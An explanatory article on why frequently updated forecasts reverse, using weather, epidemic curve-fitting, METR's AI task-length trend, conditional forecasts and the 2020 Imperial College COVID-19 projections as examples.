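# Why frequently updated forecasts reverse, and how to report that they may

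## What it means for a forecast to be updated and to reverse

A forecast is a number, or a set of numbers, that estimates something nobody has measured yet from existing measurements. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020) use much the same definition in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, and point out that it includes estimates for the recent past. If case counts are available only up to 1 April, an estimate made on 1 May for 15 April is a forecast. Forecasters call this kind a nowcast.

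Many forecasters regularly replace their forecasts with new ones. Weather centres rerun their models at least twice a day, election forecasters rerun theirs as polls come in, and the actuaries of US Social Security redo their population projection every year. Sometimes the new forecast reverses the last one. For example, a forecast that the economy will grow may be replaced by one that it will shrink, or a candidate who was likely to win may become likely to lose.

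### Five forecasts of one Saturday

In a made-up example, a weather office forecasts Saturday's highest temperature every morning from Monday to Friday, predicting 24, 19, 23, 18 and 21 degrees Celsius in turn.

| Issued | Horizon | Forecast for Saturday | Revision | Side of 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 days | 24 | | above |
| Tuesday | 4 days | 19 | −5 | below |
| Wednesday | 3 days | 23 | +4 | above |
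| Thursday | 2 days | 18 | −5 | below |
| Friday | 1 day | 21 | +3 | above |

The *forecast origin* is the date on which the office makes a forecast, and it determines which data the office can use. Tuesday's forecast can use data from Monday afternoon's thunderstorm, which came too late for Monday's forecast. The *horizon* is the time from the origin to the date being forecast, here five days on Monday and one day on Friday. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, calls it essential to state both. Without a date of issue, "24 degrees on Saturday" could be a five-day or a one-day forecast, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

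All five rows concern the same Saturday, which makes them a *fixed-event sequence*. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied a real sequence of this kind. Each month, Merrill Lynch asked around 70 fund managers to forecast British inflation on one fixed date, starting about two years ahead, so the horizon shrank by a month each time. The other common arrangement is a rolling event, such as a monthly survey of expected inflation twelve months ahead. If the forecast in that survey drops from 3% to 2%, the respondents may not have changed their minds, because the two forecasts concern different months. It's easy to mistake such a change for a revision, including on a weather page, where "tomorrow" refers to a different day each day.

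Forecasters can produce a fixed-event sequence without intending to. *On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual case, in which a forecaster predicts six steps ahead, waits one step, and predicts six steps ahead again. The windows overlap, so each date receives up to six forecasts.

A *revision* is the difference between two successive forecasts of the same outcome: the new one minus the old one. Bakhshi and colleagues derive that, if the step from the final forecast to the measured value also counts as a revision, the error of any forecast (the measured value minus the forecast) equals the sum of all later revisions. For example, if Monday's forecast for Saturday was 24 degrees and Saturday reaches 22, the later revisions might be −5, +4, −5, +3 and finally +1, which add up to −2. A forecast that is wrong on Monday therefore has to move by Saturday,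 but its route can vary. In this example, the revisions cover 18 degrees in total for a net change of 2.

A *flip-flop* is a revision that the next revision entirely or mostly undoes. Tuesday's 5-degree drop was a flip-flop because the forecast rose 4 degrees on Wednesday. Wednesday's rise and Thursday's drop were also flip-flops.

Meteorologists use a stricter definition of a reversal. *Forecast Inconsistencies*, by Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, defines a flip-flop as two consecutive jumps in opposite directions, each larger than half the average change between runs, so that small wobbles don't count. Its main example comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre's run from midnight on 16 February 2008 predicted a ridge, a northward bulge of high pressure, over the UK on 23 February. The run twelve hours later predicted a much flatter west-to-east flow, and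 the run twelve hours after that predicted the ridge again. The average of the centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, jumped along with the main forecast.

A forecast can be revised often without reversing. The manual page for the *Flip-Flop Index*, a measure of such reversals in the Python package scores, gives an invented forecast that falls from 28 to 21 degrees over a week, a degree or two at a time. It changes almost daily but never flip-flops. Variation among forecasts of the same date goes by several names. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists churn, inconsistency, jumpiness and incongruence, and supply-chain planners call it "nervousness".

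### A reversal needs a line to cross

A *reversal* is a revision that moves a forecast from one side to the other. The reader decides what the sides are.

The same forecasts can reverse a different number of times depending on the threshold for a decision. If an outdoor pool opens when Saturday's forecast is above 20 degrees, every revision in the table is a reversal: open, closed, open, closed, open. With a limit of 22 degrees there are three reversals, because Thursday's 18 and Friday's 21 both mean closed. With a limit of 25 there are none, because every forecast means closed.

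The size of a revision is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a reversal. A revision from 20.5 to 19.5 degrees is a reversal for the first manager, while one from 30 to 24 is not. In economics the line is usually zero growth, so news reports use the word "recession" when a forecast slips from 0.2% to −0.1%. They may not use it when a forecast falls from 3% to 1%, which is a far bigger change. In elections the line is an even chance of winning.

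Some forecasters build the threshold into the forecast. One target that Lauer and colleagues list is whether the number of cases in a given week will exceed a stated threshold. Hospitals often want to know this, but a yes-or-no answer omits how close the forecast was to the threshold, which matters a lot for reversals. A forecast near the threshold will reverse often, however good it is, because any honest response to new data can move it across.

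### Single numbers, ranges and probabilities

So far the office has issued *point forecasts*, single numbers with no indication of how far off they might be. Lauer and colleagues give the example of a forecast of 25 cases of dengue haemorrhagic fever in Singapore in a particular week. Even if 25 is the most likely count, the chance of exactly 25 cases may be only 10%.

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. Chatfield distinguishes it from a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true average of a population. The standard 95% prediction interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the forecast error, assuming that the errors follow a normal curve. Under the same assumption, the point forecast and standard deviation also give the probability that the outcome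 will exceed any chosen threshold.

Suppose the office's error has a standard deviation of 4 degrees at five days, and that this shrinks by half a degree a day:

| Issued | Forecast | Standard deviation of error | 95% interval | Chance of more than 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 24 | 4 | 16 to 32 | 84% |
| Tuesday | 19 | 3.5 | 12 to 26 | 39% |
| Wednesday | 23 | 3 | 17 to 29 | 84% |
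| Thursday | 18 | 2.5 | 13 to 23 | 21% |
| Friday | 21 | 2 | 17 to 25 | 69% |

All five intervals include 20 degrees. The pool manager, who saw only the point forecasts, got four reversals. If the office had published the ranges, the manager would have known from Monday on not to count on either "open" or "closed". The probabilities also change, and they cross 50% exactly when the point forecast crosses 20 degrees. But a 39% chance of reaching 20 degrees, unlike "19 degrees, closed", shows that the pool could still open.

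None of this helps if the stated probabilities are wrong. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. If 95% prediction intervals are calibrated, about 95% of them contain the outcome.

We can tell whether the office is calibrated from a few hundred Saturdays, but not from one. Chatfield warns that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, mostly because models fit the past better than they forecast the future. The forecaster may have picked the wrong model, or the world may have changed since the data came in. A reader given an interval that is too narrow will mistake an ordinary revision for a shock.

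### What can differ between two updates

An update doesn't have to change the model. Imagine that the office uses a crude formula, in which any departure from the seasonal normal of 18 degrees shrinks by a tenth each day. Monday's reading is 28, ten degrees above normal. Five days later about 5.9 of those ten degrees are left, which gives the forecast of 24. On Tuesday the office can put Tuesday's reading into the same formula, which moves only the origin. Or it can *refit*, that is, estimate the rate of shrinkage again with the newer data included. If the new estimate is a fifth instead of a tenth, the same reading of 28 would have given 21 degrees for Saturday, so refitting alone lowers the forecast by almost three degrees.

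Spiliotis and Petropoulos, in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, describe the usual practice as choosing the model's form and estimating its parameters again at every review. They argue that this may add instability for no benefit. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested something similar on three large collections of sales and other data. He moved the forecast origin forward one step at a time and varied only how often the models were refitted, from every week to never. With fewer refits, the point forecasts of most models were as steady or steadier. So at least part of the movement that users see comes from refitting.

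Four things can differ between two updates:

- New observations: readings that have come in since the last origin.
- Corrected old observations: Monday's 28 came from a faulty thermometer, and the true figure was 25.
- A changed model: a refit, a different formula, or a forecaster's adjustment by hand.
- Changed assumptions: a new value for something the model takes as given, such as the sea temperature for the week.

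Economists who break down changes in nowcasts use nearly the same list. *The nowcast revision analysis extended* (Hayashi and Tachi, 2021) attributes them to new observations, data revisions and parameter changes. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 5 April lists data revisions and parameter revisions on separate lines. Corrections to old data had added 0.064 percentage points to an estimate of GDP growth that stood at 1.40%, and new parameters had added 0.004. The unemployment figure released that morning made no difference at three decimal places.

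Changed assumptions matter most at long horizons. In its 2026 projection of the US population, the Social Security Administration (2026) lowered the long-run fertility rate from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75, and lowered future immigration as well. According to *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) by CRFB, a Washington budget group, four changes to methods and program data in the same annual round worsened the program's long-run balance by 0.05% of taxable payroll. One of them was a better model of how many people over 75 keep working. Part of the change between the 2025 and 2026 totals therefore comes from revisions to the model rather than from a worsening of the country's prospects.

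### Learning or fault

Knowing which of the four sources a revision came from is not enough to determine whether a change of direction reflects learning or a fault. A new reading can be noise that the model weights too heavily, and a new fertility assumption can be an overdue correction for what the birth records already showed.

*Spare change*, an article on judging revised weather forecasts, describes how people may take frequent or large changes as proof of a poor forecast and lose trust over time. Forecasters know this, and it affects what they publish. Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2018), in *Flip-Flop Index*, report that weather forecasters hesitate to change a published forecast if they might have to change it back. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, describes a forecaster who smoothed his numbers because "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy".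 Smoothing is also a fault, because the forecaster is withholding information, but users can't see it.

Steadiness is also a weak guide to accuracy. When Zsótér and colleagues grouped weather forecasts by how many times in a row they had jumped, the errors of the jumpy forecasts differed only slightly from those of the steady ones. The amount of disagreement among the members of an ensemble was a much better guide to the error.

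Van Belle and colleagues constructed a toy example in which two forecasters each predict demand for a perishable product three times before it goes on sale. Both are off by an average of 4 units at first, then 2, then 1. The steady forecaster's errors stay on the same side of actual demand, while the jumpy forecaster's switch sides each time. Their accuracy scores are practically identical at every horizon, but the jumpy forecaster's revisions are three times as large. A seller who orders stock based on each forecast and pays to change the order earns about 1% to 2% less by following the jumpy forecaster.

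The steady forecaster is better for the seller, but no better at learning from new information than the jumpy one. Anyone who watches the steady forecaster for a while can guess that a downward revision will be followed by another, and anyone who watches the jumpy one can guess that it will be followed by an upward revision. In a sound sequence of forecasts, nobody could predict the direction of the next revision this way, because the best guess of the next forecast is always the current one. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

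The Saturday forecasts allow a rough check of this kind. Bakhshi and colleagues show that if every revision is pure news, the variance of Monday's error equals the variance of Tuesday's error plus the variance of the revision between them. With the office's standard deviations of 4 and 3.5 degrees, the revision has a variance of 16 − 12.25 = 3.75, so a typical move is about 1.9 degrees. The forecast moved by 5. The other three revisions are also two to three times the size the stated errors imply, and four such revisions in one week are unlikely to be luck. Either the office understates its errors or it reacts too strongly to each day's data. If its past Monday forecasts have usually missed by much more than 4 degrees, the stated errors are too small; otherwise, the office is overreacting.

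## How one new observation can overturn an extrapolation

A forecaster can overreact to the latest reading without making an arithmetic mistake. To extrapolate is to extend a pattern in past data to later dates. The most common method, fitting a straight line by least squares, gives the newest observation more weight than any other.

### The weights in a straight-line forecast

Suppose a hospital counts its admissions for ten days and wants a forecast for day 20. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the ten points. This line always passes through the average count on the average day, so the forecast is the average count plus the slope times the distance from the average day to day 20. The slope is a weighted sum of the counts, which makes the forecast one too. The weight of the count on day x_i is

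w_i = 1/n + (x_i − mean)(x_f − mean)/Sxx

where n is the number of points, "mean" is the average day, x_f is the target day and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (x_i − mean)².

For a least-squares line fitted to admissions on days 1 to 10, the mean day is 5.5 and the sum of squared deviations from it (Sxx) is 82.5. In a forecast for day 20, the day 10 count has a weight of 0.1 + 4.5 × 14.5/82.5 = 0.89, so ten extra admissions that day raise the forecast by about nine. A higher start makes the line flatter, so the day 1 count has a negative weight, 0.1 − 0.79 = −0.69, and ten extra admissions that day lower the forecast by about seven.

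Yesterday's forecast already used the first nine counts, so only the tenth can change it today. The revision is 0.89 times the gap between the tenth count and the old line's value for day 10. If the tenth count falls on the old line, the forecast does not change.

Suppose the first nine counts were 101, 102 and so on up to 109. The fitted line rises by one a day and gives 110 for day 10 and 120 for day 20. Then one ward sends its figures late, and the count for day 10 is 90. The forecast for day 20 drops by 0.89 × 20, to 102, and the slope goes from +1 to −0.09, so one late report has changed a forecast of growth into one of decline. If the count for day 11 is 111, as the old line predicted, the slope rises to +0.27 and the forecast is for growth again.

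The last point's weight grows as the hospital forecasts further ahead. It is 0.4 in a forecast for day 11 and 1.44 in a forecast for day 30, so an error of 10 in the last count shifts the day-30 forecast by about 14. A longer record reduces the weight, to only 0.19 in a ten-day-ahead forecast based on 30 days of data. But using the longer record makes sense only if the same trend held for all 30 days. A forecaster who suspects that the trend has just changed will drop the old data, which increases the newest point's weight again.

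### Errors that multiply

Early in an epidemic, cases tend to grow by a constant percentage per day, so forecasters fit the line to the logarithms of the counts. The weights are the same as before, but an error in a count now multiplies the forecast instead of adding to it. If the last of ten counts is 20% too high, the forecast for day 20 is too high by a factor of 1.2 to the power 0.89, or 1.18. For day 40 the factor is 1.43.

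Those seemingly small percentages can amount to many cases because the case count grows quickly. If the true count on day 10 is 1,000 and cases double every three days, counting 200 extra cases on day 10 adds about 1,800 cases to the forecast for day 20.

An exponential curve never peaks, and people in an epidemic mostly want to know when it will peak and how many will have caught the disease by the end. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-shaped curve such as the logistic:

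C(t) = a/(1 + exp(−c(t − t0)))

C(t) is the total number of cases up to day t, a is the final total, c is the early growth rate, and t0 is the inflection point, the day when new cases peak and the total reaches half of a.

Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, show why this goes wrong before the inflection. Long before t0, the term exp(−c(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Dropping it leaves

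C(t) ≈ a·exp(c(t − t0)) = A·exp(ct), where A = a·exp(−c·t0)

Early case counts, which grow roughly as A·exp(c·t), determine A and the growth rate c but not the final total a, because a larger total with a later inflection gives the same A. If cases double every three days, an epidemic of 100,000 cases that reaches its inflection on day 40 starts out the same as one of 1.6 million that reaches it on day 52. Since a = A·exp(c·t0), where t0 is the day of inflection, a small error in c becomes an exponentially larger error in a.

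Early data do contain a faint trace of the final size. A little algebra shows that the logistic curve lies below the pure exponential by the fraction C/a, which is the share of the epidemic that is already over. So if the earlier days establish an exponential that would reach 5,000 cases today, the final total is today's count divided by its shortfall from 5,000. With cases doubling every three days:

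| Count reported today | Shortfall | In 3 days | In 10 days | In 30 days | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 10% | 8,200 | 23,800 | 44,600 | 45,000 |
| 4,750 | 5% | 9,000 | 32,900 | 93,300 | 95,000 |
| 4,950 | 1% | 9,800 | 45,700 | 451,000 | 495,000 |
| 5,000 | none | 10,000 | 50,400 | 5.1 million | no limit |

Raising today's reported case count from 4,750 to 4,950 multiplies the projected final total by five. This example is simplified because it treats the growth rate as known. A real fit has to estimate the growth rate from the same few points, which makes the projected total even less certain.

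### Refitting the curves of March 2020

Faranda and colleagues repeatedly fitted the logistic curve to French counts from 4 to 20 March 2020, first dropping days from the beginning and then from the end. The fits were more stable when they dropped the oldest days than when they dropped the most recent ones.

Faranda and colleagues next treated the last count as uncertain. They replaced it with a random number whose average was the reported count and whose standard deviation was 20% of that count, then refitted the curve. They did this 100 times each for the UK, France and Italy. For the UK, the 100 curves spread so widely that they showed only that the epidemic was growing exponentially. For Italy, where the epidemic was further along, the spread was smaller. They report that a 20% error in the last count can put the projected final total off by several orders of magnitude. Varying the first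 count or a middle one in the same way made very little difference.

The usual measures of fit did not show this. R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, was above 0.99 in every French fit, and the confidence intervals were no wider than the plotted line. Each day's running total includes all the earlier ones, so the points form a smooth curve, and many formulas can fit a smooth curve closely but give different forecasts.

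The test is harsh in two ways. First, a uniform distribution with a standard deviation of 20% extends about 35% either side, and a running total rarely drops that much. It can jump, though. Buckman, Glick and colleagues (2020) note in *Replicating and projecting the path of COVID-19 with a model-implied reproduction number* that Wuhan's death toll went from 2,579 to 3,869 in a single correction on 17 April. Second, Faranda and colleagues appear to have fitted the counts themselves rather than their logarithms, which gives more weight to the latest and largest counts. That probably explains why the first point mattered so little in their test, although it has a weight of −0.69 in the hospital's straight line.

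They also applied noise to a simulated epidemic, in which people moved from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered. They varied one of the simulation's daily rates at random by about 20%. Varying the incubation rate mostly changed the timing, while varying the infection or recovery rate changed the final total by around 20%. The same noise could change a fitted forecast by orders of magnitude, so most of the instability comes from the fitting. However, the simulation started with a known number of susceptible people, which is a big advantage that forecasters lack.

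Real data produce the same swings without artificial noise. In *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020) fitted a Richards curve, a more flexible relative of the logistic, to case counts from two Brazilian states. They refitted it with data ending on different dates. Around 28 May, daily reports dipped in both states, probably because of delays in diagnosis or notification, and the fitted curves predicted that the peak was very near. Reports then jumped. In Ceará, the fit to data up to 10 June was more pessimistic than the fit to data up to 29 June. The estimates of Ceará's final total varied so much between mid-April and early July that Martinez and colleagues had to plot them on a logarithmic scale.

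### A bend that may not lead to a peak

Another weakness of the logistic curve as a forecasting tool is that it always levels off, so fitting one assumes that the epidemic will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied a model in which the epidemic may not peak.

In their model, healthy people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, for essential jobs or by breaking the rules. The share still exposed settles at p/(q+p). If each infected person would infect R0 others without any measures, that number settles at R0·p/(q+p) under confinement. Confinement ends the growth only if this is below 1. If it is above 1, the epidemic slows and then returns to exponential growth at a lower rate, until it runs out of people to infect.

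The curve bends in both cases, because people are moving into confinement in both. Castro and colleagues give a formula for the number of active cases, and a set of rates close to those they estimated for Spain: an infection rate of 0.425 a day, a rate of recovery or death of 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007. (These give an R0 of about 20, which nobody should take literally. The model follows only diagnosed cases, and its parameters are whatever values make the curve fit.) With these rates R0·p/(q+p) is about 2, so confinement fails. If p were 0.002 instead, it would be about 0.6, and confinement would work. The formula gives these multiples of the number of active cases on the first day of confinement:

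| Days since confinement began | p = 0.007 (fails) | p = 0.002 (works) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 76 | 71 |
| 60 | 870 | 340 |
| 120 | 3,600 | 250 |

On day 18 the two epidemics differ by 7%. Cases are growing by about 13% a day in one and 12% in the other, down from 40% before confinement. Ordinary reporting errors could easily hide the difference. Yet one will peak around day 62, while the other will be doubling every month.

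Spain was at this stage on 29 March 2020, 18 days after it closed its schools. Castro and colleagues fitted their model to the data up to then with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of parameter values weighted by how well they match the data. The epidemic peaked in 26% of the resulting forecasts and only slowed in the other 74%. The 2.5% quantile of the forecasts showed a flattening curve, while the 97.5% quantile showed continued exponential growth.

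Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. This doesn't show that 26% was too low, because the forecast assumed the looser lockdown in place before 30 March, when the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks.

To test whether better data would have helped, Castro and colleagues generated perfect data from their own model, using the rates above, and fitted the model to the growth phase alone. The forecasts still diverged, and 3% of them showed confinement working when it had failed. They conclude that the uncertainty isn't due to poor data. But 3% is much less than 26%, so clean data would apparently have settled most of the doubt about whether confinement was working. It would have helped less in predicting the number of cases. The fitting method also allows for noise even when there is none, which may account for part of the remaining spread.

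Castro and colleagues also found, in both the Spanish and the perfect data, that extra days of data don't always narrow the forecast. They don't isolate the cause, but in their regional fits, the regions closest to the threshold had the widest forecasts. This suggests that a new observation can widen the range by moving the estimate towards the threshold.

### What short forecasts can still do

In the table of logistic forecasts, reports of 4,750 and 4,950 cases lead to final totals that differ by a factor of five, but the forecasts for three days ahead are 9,000 and 9,800, a difference of 8%. The curves all fit the same past and start from nearly the same place, so they take time to separate. A health service can use the three-day forecast to plan beds even when it has almost no idea of the final total.

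How far ahead a short-term forecast is reliable depends on the stage of the epidemic. When Castro and colleagues refitted their model with Spanish data up to the peak, the real counts diverged from the most likely path after about two weeks. When fitted three weeks after the peak, the model still gave a range of about three months for the date when active cases would fall below 1,000. Martinez and colleagues likewise expect short-term forecasts to be more reliable than long-term ones, but warn that the volatile last few days of data affect short-term forecasts too.

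Buckman and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found the same pattern in a model that allowed people to become more careful as infections rose. They refitted it to data ending on a series of dates and plotted the projections for China and the United States. Early projections were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, and they could change a lot from one week to the next. They became steadier after the peak, but it's hard to know when the peak has passed. Active cases in the US reached a high on 30 May 2020 and fell for five days, then rose again until at least mid-July.

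Some of this uncertainty would remain even if forecasters knew the present exactly. *Epidemic Forecast Follies*, by Krapivsky and Redner, simulates an epidemic that starts with one case, with each person infecting 2.5 others. In each round of infection, restrictions cut that number by a random amount between 0 and 10%. Over five million runs, epidemics typically lasted about 18 rounds, with fairly little variation. The most common size was about 10,000 infections, but some epidemics infected a few thousand people and others more than ten million. Krapivsky and Redner say their model has little connection to how epidemics really unfold, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they show how small differences in policy compound into very different totals.

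### Refitting the trend in AI task length

A well-known trend line in artificial intelligence depends on the same arithmetic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each model by the length of the software tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines this length as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR calls it the "50% time horizon", which is unrelated to a forecast's horizon. METR plots the logarithm of this length against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time. A new model's point usually falls at the far right of the plot, where it affects the slope most.

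In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR explains why it doesn't fit a logistic curve to them. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small changes in them can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". Faranda and colleagues ran into the same problem in March 2020.

The first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. By August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 135 days for 2025 alone and 185 days for 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced part of its task set, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks, and measured 14 models again. The doubling time changed a lot for recent models and not at all for the full period, for which METR kept the old figures for the earliest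 models:

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Task length one year on, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 90 hours |

The last column starts from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of late 2025, and extends each trend for a year.

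This revision came from changed estimates for existing models, not from new models. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Early points have negative weights in a forecast and late points have positive ones, so both changes raised the forecast by making the trend line steeper. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revision partly reflects a change in what METR is measuring.

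A few weeks later, a new model did overturn a forecast. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, had predicted that the longest task length at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. From 12 hours, even the old seven-month doubling time gives about 35 hours by the end of the year.

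The 95% interval for that one measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extrapolating from each end in the same way gives a range of 15 to nearly 190 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the best models, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that her January forecast was much too conservative.

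She was right. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time in that update is about 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is well past Cotra's median for the end of the year and close to the 37 hours that the trend since 2023 implied. A forecaster who had dismissed Opus 4.6 as a noisy last data point would have forecast less accurately than one who took it seriously.

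The change from 89 days in January to 3.6 months, about 110 days, is weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR had again added much longer tasks in between.

Extrapolating a straight line on a logarithmic chart also means assuming that every tenfold increase in task length is equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the task lengths of 26 AI systems without this assumption. He found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks which take them 30, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a trend fitted to the earlier period would overstate the pace of later progress.

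The doubling time is more robust than the individual task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when AI reaches a given task length by a little over four months.

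ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length. If METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, the human times for long tasks are too short. That would make the newest models' task lengths too low and the published doubling time longer than the true one.

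## Conditional forecasts and predictions

To judge whether a forecast has failed or reversed, a reader must know what it assumes about the future. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March 2020, so the peak in April was not a fair test of Castro and colleagues' forecast.

A *conditional forecast* describes what will happen if stated assumptions about the future hold. A *prediction* describes what will happen, allowing for the chance that each assumption fails. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, calls a prediction an "unconditional forecast" and points out that forecasters need not believe the assumptions behind a conditional forecast. For example, an economist can forecast inflation for a world in which energy costs 20% more without expecting energy prices to rise.

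Every forecast depends on past data, so the word "unconditional" is slightly misleading. If Y is the outcome, D the data so far and S an assumption about the future, a prediction is P(Y | D), the probability of Y given D. A conditional forecast is P(Y | D, S), which also assumes S, even though S may not happen.

One way to tell a prediction from a conditional forecast is to ask whether the forecasters would change the number if they learned that an assumption would probably fail. They would change a prediction but not a conditional forecast. By this test, many published forecasts are conditional but not labeled as such. The straight line through the hospital's admissions is an example, because the formula would give the same forecast even if the hospital planned to close a ward.

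Conditional forecasts and predictions overlap in practice. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models of "what will happen" from models of "what would happen if", but finds no sharp boundary between them. Models of what will happen usually cover only a few weeks, because behaviour and new variants are hard to foresee beyond that. Even a four-week forecast may assume that no government will suddenly impose a lockdown, but that assumption seldom fails within four weeks.

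### Projections, scenarios and forecasts

Different fields use different words for the two kinds of statement:

| Field | What will happen | What would happen if |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | forecast | projection, scenario projection |
| Climate science | prediction | projection |
| Economics | unconditional forecast | conditional forecast, but often just "forecast" or "projection" |
| Government budgets | seldom published | baseline, forward estimate |

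Epidemiologists use forecasting terms fairly consistently. In *How to Forecast a Pandemic*, Reich (2021) describes nowcasts as covering recent weeks, forecasts as covering the next few weeks, and projections as extending months beyond that, under stated assumptions about restrictions, vaccination and new strains.

In climate science, a prediction starts from the measured state of the oceans and atmosphere and covers a few seasons to about a decade. A projection typically runs to 2100 and shows how the climate would respond to an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change generally gives no probabilities for the emission paths, so readers can't combine its projections into a prediction unless somebody else supplies those probabilities.

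Economists use the words most loosely. The Bank of England publishes a "central projection", which is conditional by Bernanke's definition and which newspapers call its forecast.

The meaning of "scenario" also varies. In climate science it usually means the input, such as an emission path. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, define it as a plausible story of how events could unfold, including the resulting inflation. They use "sensitivity analysis" for changing a single assumption and rerunning the model.

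### Getting from one to the other

A forecaster who has a conditional forecast for each scenario can turn them into a prediction by weighting each one by the chance of its scenario:

P(Y) = sum over all S of P(Y | S) · P(S)

The same rule applies to averages. Suppose that an epidemic will kill 20,000 people if distancing continues and 200,000 if it doesn't, and that distancing has a 0.9 chance of continuing. The expected toll is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 200,000 = 38,000. Then the government starts to talk about reopening, and the chance falls to 0.4. The expected toll is now 0.4 × 20,000 + 0.6 × 200,000 = 128,000.

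The prediction has more than tripled, although neither conditional forecast has changed and nobody has learned anything new about the virus. It has also reversed on whether deaths will exceed 100,000. The chance of that rose from 10% to 60%, if we treat the two conditional tolls as exact.

New data about the disease can change the expected toll much less. If a refit raises the toll under distancing from 20,000 to 30,000 while the chance of distancing stays at 0.4, the expected toll rises by only 4,000. A reader who sees only the expected toll can't tell these two kinds of revision apart. That reader also can't see that everyone in this example expects about 20,000 or about 200,000 deaths, not 128,000.

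The formula requires scenarios that together cover every possibility, and real sets of scenarios rarely do. The Scenario Modeling Hub, which Howerton and colleagues evaluate, has asked several teams since December 2020 to project the US epidemic under four shared scenarios at a time. In 7 of its 14 published rounds, a change in the dominant variant made reality diverge sharply from the scenarios. Splitting 100% between the four scenarios would have left out a fifth possibility, "none of these", which should have been given a probability of roughly one half.

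Another difficulty is that "if distancing continues" can mean either "in the cases where people do keep distancing" or "if the government makes them keep distancing". People may distance for longest where deaths are highest, so the death toll could be higher under the first meaning than under the second. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November describes the same problem with interest rates. Central banks often raise rates when inflation is rising, so the two go up together, but higher rates don't cause higher inflation. An official choosing a policy needs the second kind of number, while the sum has to use the first. Most scenario models produce the second, because the modeller sets the policy directly.

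### The Imperial College report

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published estimates of COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain under different policies. They estimated about 510,000 deaths if nobody did anything, which they called unlikely. They estimated about 250,000 if the government isolated cases, quarantined their households and kept older people apart from others, and tens of thousands or fewer if it also imposed distancing on everyone and closed schools.

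Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Some commentators reported this as a retraction, saying he had cut his forecast from 500,000 to 20,000. He replied that his estimate of how deadly the virus was had not changed, and that the latest data suggested it spread slightly faster than he had thought.

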